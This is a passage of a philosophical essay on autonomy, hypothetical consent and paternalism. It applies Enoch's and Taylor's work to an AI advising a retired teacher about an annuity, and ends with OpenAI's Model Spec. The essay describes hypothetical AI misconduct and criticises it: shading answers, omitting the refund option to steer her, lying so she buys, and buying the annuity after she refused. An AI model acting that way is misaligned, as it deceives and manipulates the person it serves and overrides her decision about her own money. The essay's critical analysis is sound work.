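Confirming the facts could also make her too confident in the rest of the advice, much as the freelancers in the online experiment became more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong. She might confirm the quote, the contract and the mortality table, and then accept the AI's view of the inheritance because everything else was correct. A developer should therefore ask her about the $46 separately, and shouldn't count the facts she has confirmed as evidence for the AI's answer about it.

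## Autonomy and paternalism when the two standards disagree

Suppose the teacher cares most about never running short, and the AI recommends the plain annuity. The explanation is fair, and she asks everything she wants to ask. She learns what inflation would do to her income, that her children would receive nothing, and that a refund would cost her $46 a month. Her idealized judge would approve the recommendation, but she turns it down because she can't bear to hand over $200,000 at once.

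The case for siding with her runs as follows.

1. What happens to her savings is hers to decide.
2. Only a decision she actually makes exercises that authority.
3. What she would accept under better conditions isn't a decision she has made.
4. So the judge's approval can't take the place of her acceptance.

This doesn't depend on her being right about annuities. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, begins with cases that seem to count against it. A patient arrives unconscious at an emergency room and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's consent for this, which she can't give, but she surely would if she were awake. In another case, a traveler is about to step onto a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. A bystander doesn't speak his language and has no time to wait for an interpreter, so he holds the traveler back. The traveler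 objects, but he would have changed his plans if he had known about the danger.

The patient's body is still hers, and where the traveler walks is still up to him, so neither case is a reason to doubt that such decisions belong to the person. It is harder to maintain that only the person's actual decision can justify what others do, because the doctor acts without any decision from the patient and the bystander acts against the decision the traveler made.

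In both cases, though, the person has no chance to decide knowing the important fact. The teacher is awake and has heard a fair explanation, as the traveler could have with an interpreter. If an interpreter told the traveler about the bridge and he still wanted to cross, nobody could say that he would agree to stop if he knew. The same is true of the teacher, at least for the facts she has heard. A judge who still disagrees with her must differ in some other way, such as reasoning better or knowing things the AI couldn't have told her.

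A hypothetical yes also may not carry over to the real situation. Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which an absent colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Enoch suggests that here we may need to ask what an ideal adviser would want done to the actual person. The teacher's judge could then approve of the AI's advice and still object to anyone buying the annuity after she has said no.

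### Two objections to hypothetical consent

One objection to giving hypothetical consent any moral weight is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it. A borrower may take a car if its owner has agreed to lend it, but not merely because she would have agreed. Enoch compares relying on hypothetical consent to giving someone a medal because he would have won under other conditions.

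The other objection is that the justification comes entirely from the reasons behind the hypothetical consent. The unconscious patient would consent because she wants to live and cares about people and projects. Those already seem to be good enough reasons to give her blood, so it is unclear what her hypothetical consent adds. Enoch calls the precise version of this objection the Transitivity Argument. It has five steps when applied to the annuity.

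1. The AI is right to recommend the annuity because the teacher's idealized judge would approve.
2. The judge would approve because of certain reasons, such as the teacher's fear of being poor at 90.
3. If A holds because of B, and B holds because of C, then A holds because of C.
4. So the AI is right to recommend the annuity because of those reasons.
5. So the judge's approval does nothing to justify the recommendation.

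A defender of the judge could avoid the argument by weakening step 1 and treating the judge's approval only as evidence that the answer is good. Enoch allows this, but he thinks people usually want hypothetical consent to be more than evidence.

Denying step 2 would mean claiming that the judge approves for no reason. This is implausible, because the point of imagining an informed judge is that she responds to the relevant considerations.

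Step 3 may fail if "because" shifts from naming a cause to naming a justification. If the patient would consent only because of a superstition about blood, the superstition would cause her consent but justify neither the consent nor the transfusion. This is little help to a defender of the idealized judge, because the judge makes no errors and so presumably approves for good reasons.

Enoch therefore grants everything up to step 4 but rejects the move to step 5, which he explains with a comparison from science. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a biologist wants to know why a plant can absorb the substance, solubility may be the best explanation, because the plant could absorb it with any of those structures. Similarly, the patient might consent because she fears death, obeys doctors blindly or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor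 may treat her in all these cases, and in almost no others, then what matters is that she would consent, whatever her reasons.

A variation on the case supports him. Suppose the unconscious patient is a Christian Scientist who would refuse blood on religious grounds. Surviving could benefit her as much as the other patient, but giving her the transfusion seems morally worse, so the benefit alone can't explain the difference.

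Enoch's answer works better for some hypothetical conditions than for others. If the traveler would turn back on learning about the bridge, his reasons for doing so don't matter. But asking what someone would accept if he were rational may already mean asking what he has good reason to accept, and then those reasons matter rather than his hypothetical acceptance. A fair explanation removes much of the difference in information between the idealized judge and the teacher, so any remaining disagreement may well come from their reasoning, where Enoch's answer is weakest. In that case the AI should tell the teacher the judge's reasons, since the judge's approval matters only because of them.

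### Sovereignty and nonalienation

Enoch asks why actual consent matters in order to find out when hypothetical consent can replace it. Hypothetical water is no use to a thirsty person, who wants water because it quenches thirst. But consent may matter for more than one reason, and hypothetical consent could satisfy some of those reasons and not others.

He compares five patients who need blood. Two are conscious and refuse it, one because she is a Christian Scientist and one because he is afraid of needles. Two are unconscious and would refuse for the same reasons. The last is unconscious and would agree.

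| Patient | Is sovereignty at stake? | Is nonalienation at stake? |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, would agree | hardly | no |
| Unconscious, afraid of needles | hardly | no |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | hardly | yes |
| Conscious, afraid of needles | yes | no |
| Conscious Christian Scientist | yes | yes |

Enoch thinks a doctor may treat the patients in the top two rows. He isn't sure about the other three, but he is confident that treating a Christian Scientist is worse than treating someone who is afraid of needles, whether or not they are conscious.

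Rationality doesn't explain this difference, because we can suppose that both the faith and the fear would disappear if the patients were fully rational. Later approval doesn't explain it either, because the difference remains even if the Christian Scientist would be perfectly happy about the transfusion afterwards. This is a problem for a developer who judges advice only by how the asker feels about it years later.

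Enoch explains the difference by the depth of the commitment, drawing on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work on desires about desires. The anxious patient may well wish he weren't afraid and not want his fear to decide for him. The Christian Scientist wants to keep her faith and act on it, and she sees it as part of who she is. Respecting nonalienation means treating people in ways that fit such commitments. Hypothetical consent can help here because what people would agree to often depends on their deepest commitments.

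Sovereignty is having the final say. Enoch imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt at dinner because she worries about his health. None of his deep commitments involves salt, but once he insists that it is his body and his decision, she should pass it, whatever he would have decided under other conditions. He takes the same view of politics, where a dictatorship that happened to fit everyone's deep commitments would still deny them the final say.

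The teacher's refusal could resemble either patient's. If she can't bear to hand over a large sum but wishes this fear didn't rule her, the judge who recommends the annuity may represent her better than the fear does. If instead her mother saved the money and the teacher promised to pass it on, a judge who sets the promise aside has lost something central to her, and the recommendation fails on nonalienation too. In both cases, her refusal settles what happens to the money.

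People's actual decisions can also go against their deep commitments. Enoch describes a Christian Scientist who loses his nerve and asks for a blood transfusion. Enoch thinks the doctor should give it, possibly because the decision is the patient's. If the teacher became frightened and wanted the annuity despite her promise, the AI could remind her of the promise, but her acceptance would still count.

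Sovereignty therefore mainly concerns what anyone may do with her savings, and nonalienation what the AI should recommend. An AI that only answers questions can respect her refusal by not pressing her further, and it need not pretend to have changed its mind. If it could also move her money, buying the annuity after she refused would violate her sovereignty, even if every version of the judge approved of the contract.

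The two standards give an AI different incentives after the asker rejects its answer. Under the acceptance standard, the AI gains if she changes her mind, so it has a reason to keep pressing her. Under the idealized-judge standard, an AI whose answer the judge would approve already has full credit and gains nothing by pressing her. The acceptance standard may therefore make an AI less willing to accept her decision, even though it seems to respect that decision more. The developer can avoid this by counting only her first considered verdict.

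### Paternalism toward someone who can ignore the advice

A person acts paternalistically when she interferes with someone else's choices, without his agreement, for his own good. Enoch's daughter does this when she keeps the salt. Philosophers also describe epistemic paternalism, in which someone controls what another person learns, or how he is likely to weigh it, so that his beliefs become more accurate. Courts do something similar when they keep a defendant's past convictions from a jury because jurors might give them too much weight.

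An AI that only answers questions can still be paternalistic, even though it can't stop the teacher from doing anything, because she can't ignore an influence she doesn't know about. If the AI leaves out the refund because it expects her to choose it unwisely, she can still reject the plain annuity but can't choose the refund, because she has never heard of it.

An answer is therefore paternalistic when the AI tries, for the asker's own good, to settle something that is hers to decide, in a way she can't detect and hasn't agreed to. One test is whether the influence would still work if the AI told her about it. If the AI said "I recommend this because I think you would hate to run short," she could still take the recommendation seriously. But if it said "I didn't mention the refund because you would have picked it," she would learn about the refund and could pick it.

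### Four ways to answer the teacher

Suppose the AI believes a guaranteed income would serve the teacher best, but she hopes to hear that she can keep everything in the bank.

| Act | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| States the unwelcome answer openly | recommends the plain annuity, and tells her that her children would get nothing from it and that she may give this more weight |
| Shades the answer | describes only the monthly spending money and the chance of living to 90 |
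| Withholds part | explains the plain annuity accurately but never mentions the version with a refund |
| Answers a better question | tells her how much income she should guarantee, and recommends an annuity with $100,000 |

Openly giving the asker a recommendation isn't paternalistic, however much she dislikes it. She has the information she needs to reject it, and she knows the AI is trying to persuade her. Hiding the recommendation to spare her feelings would be more paternalistic.

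Shading an answer is different, even if every sentence is true. In the annuity survey, the description of the life income apparently changed the verdicts of at least half of people, so an AI that picks the description may be making much of the decision. It may mean this kindly, as a way to help the teacher past her fear. Enoch thinks it is much less bad to hide a transfusion from the patient who is afraid of needles than from the Christian Scientist. By the same reasoning, shading an answer to get around a fear the teacher wishes she didn't have is less bad than shading it to get around her promise. But the AI would have to know whether the fear or the promise was holding her back. The simplest way to find out is to ask her, and then it no longer needs to shade the answer.

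Withholding information is harder to judge because every answer leaves something out. Taylor's *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* (2024) compares three physicians whose patient will not take any drug with sexual side effects.

- One knows that a blood pressure drug has such effects and tells him that it doesn't, because she wants him to take it.
- Another tells him the same thing and believes it.
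- The last gives him a list of side effects that someone else compiled. She knows that the list leaves these effects out, but is too lazy to mention it and doesn't care whether he takes the drug.

Taylor argues that the physician who lies takes over the patient's decision and the lazy physician does not, because only the one who lies is trying to control it. If the patient asked directly about sexual side effects, she would lie again, while the lazy physician would tell him the truth.

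A developer can ask an AI the same kind of question, checking after its recommendation whether there is a version that leaves something to the children. A false answer would be strong evidence that the AI was steering the teacher, but a true one is weaker evidence that it wasn't, since a teacher who has never heard of refunds may not think to ask. The developer should also check which facts the AI leaves out. Suppose it mentions the chance of reaching 90 in 95% of the replies that recommend the plain annuity, and the refund in 40%. If these figures are reversed when it advises against the annuity, brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

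It isn't paternalistic to withhold the teacher's chance of dying within five years if she asks not to be told. Taylor quotes the bioethicist Rosamond Rhodes, who thought that people who choose not to know relevant information leave things to chance and give up autonomy. But deciding what to find out about one's own death seems as much a part of running one's life as deciding what to do with one's savings.

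The fourth act can be helpful, because people often don't know enough to ask the most useful question. Enoch describes a composer whose score seems to contain a mistake. Correcting it might respect her sovereignty over the music, since she presumably meant to write something else. But if she insists that it isn't a mistake, someone who changes it anyway can't claim to be respecting her sovereignty.

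The teacher is there too, so the AI can ask her. It could answer her question about all her savings and then suggest that she think about how much income she needs to guarantee. If it answers a different question without telling her, she may take "$100,000" as its judgment of her original plan and never learn that it set that plan aside. This matters less when the two questions differ only by a slip, such as a missing zero, but even then the AI can mention the correction in a few words.

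### Acceptance that rests on deception or ignorance

A defender of the idealized judge can reply that counting acceptances doesn't automatically respect autonomy. Misleading explanations can win acceptance for wrong answers, and the teacher hardly exercises her authority when someone manipulates her into accepting one. Perhaps she doesn't exercise it when she accepts an answer out of ignorance, either. If so, what she would accept with better information might represent her better than what she did accept.

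The charge seems right about deception, but philosophers disagree about ignorance. Taylor uses the name "Standard View" for the claim that false beliefs and ignorance reduce a person's autonomy if they concern a deal-breaker, a fact that would have changed her decision. He illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Tom Dougherty. Courtney agrees to store Candace's antique skis, but would have refused if she had known that they once belonged to Stalin. Candace may know this and hide it, or she may have no idea. Courtney's state of mind is the same in both cases, because she means to store ordinary skis. So if her choice isn't autonomous when Candace hides the truth, it seems not to be autonomous when Candace doesn't know it either.

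Taylor rejects this view. He understands autonomy as directing oneself, and argues that someone can do this while being completely wrong. In his example, Seamus grew up in Scotland and learned about raccoons from cartoons, so he believes they are a few inches long. In America he sees ordinary raccoons, takes them for monsters and calls the police. Taylor thinks the decision to call was still Seamus's own, because facts about raccoons can't settle whether he directed himself. Taylor also points out that Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions because they think the Bible forbids them, while Catholics accept them because they read it differently. At least one of these beliefs is presumably false, but members of both groups can decide autonomously.

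The raccoon argument isn't conclusive. Taylor lets a lying physician's intentions affect the patient's autonomy because those intentions are about the patient's beliefs. But the fact that Seamus's belief about raccoons is false is also about one of his beliefs, so a defender of the Standard View can ask why that fact shouldn't affect his autonomy too. Taylor's argument from unknown alternatives is better. Suppose someone agrees to date Jill without knowing that Jack, whom he would have preferred, is available. If ignorance of any deal-breaker reduced autonomy, his choice would be less autonomous, and so would most choices people make without knowing all their options.

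Information still matters in Taylor's view, because he sets a stricter requirement for consent than for self-direction. A woman whose religion forbids cutting the skin agrees to a biopsy, thinking that it involves only a tube down her throat. He argues that she directed herself but didn't consent to the incision. Not knowing what will happen can prevent a person from consenting, but not knowing about better alternatives can't. This distinction gives four results for the teacher, who says yes to the plain annuity in every row.

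| What she gets wrong | How it happened | Did she direct herself? | Did she consent to this purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks her children will receive the payments after her death, and would have refused otherwise | honest mistake by the AI | yes | no |
| The same | the AI lied to make her buy | no | no |
| She thinks no insurer pays more, although one pays $70 a month more | honest mistake by the AI | yes | yes |
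| The same | the AI lied to make her buy | no | yes |

Taylor wants people to give autonomous consent, which requires a yes in both columns. Only the case of the honest mistake about other insurers meets this requirement. The advice in that case is still bad, as almost any idealized judge would agree, but the teacher has exercised her authority over her savings.

His account is harder to apply to an AI than to a physician because it requires someone who intends to control the decision. A model can learn in training to leave out refunds without intending anything, and its developer may only have wanted satisfied customers. On his account, the teacher would then be directing herself, even though the omission steers her as effectively as a deliberate one would. It seems better to treat a learned habit of misleading people like a lie, whether or not machines have intentions.

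The same doubts apply to refusals. If the teacher said no because of a scare story about bankrupt insurers, that decision may not express her autonomy either. But she can usually reconsider next month, perhaps at a different price, whereas she can hardly ever undo an acceptance. A developer therefore has more reason to check her understanding before she accepts than before she refuses.

### OpenAI's rules for its models

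OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI aims to maximize users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. It also wants models to give users the information they need to make their own decisions, and it forbids using them to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy.

To avoid paternalism, OpenAI puts as many instructions as possible at the lowest level of authority, where users can override them explicitly or implicitly. For example, a user who asks a model to talk like a realistic pirate has lifted the default against swearing without saying so. The model has to infer what the user would agree to, which is a modest use of hypothetical consent. The stakes are low, and the user can correct a wrong guess in the next message.

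OpenAI has revised the document several times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters when the teacher's question assumes that an annuity will leave something to her children.

A larger revision followed on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The new version has five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of them, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another, faithfulness to human intent, involves "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". A new section explains how a model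 should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want.

The description of human agency is close to Enoch's sovereignty, and helping people pursue what matters to them is close to nonalienation. Both concern actual users, and neither makes an idealized user's approval the test of a good answer. But a model's view of what matters to a user will sometimes differ from the user's own, and the model then needs a way to decide whose view prevails.

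Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The teacher's refusal is a difficult case because she has told the AI that she dreads running short, which is a reason to recommend the annuity again, but she has also turned the annuity down. A model that took both statements seriously could ask once whether she refused because of the size of the payment, mention that she could start with a smaller annuity, and then help her plan with the savings she has decided to keep.
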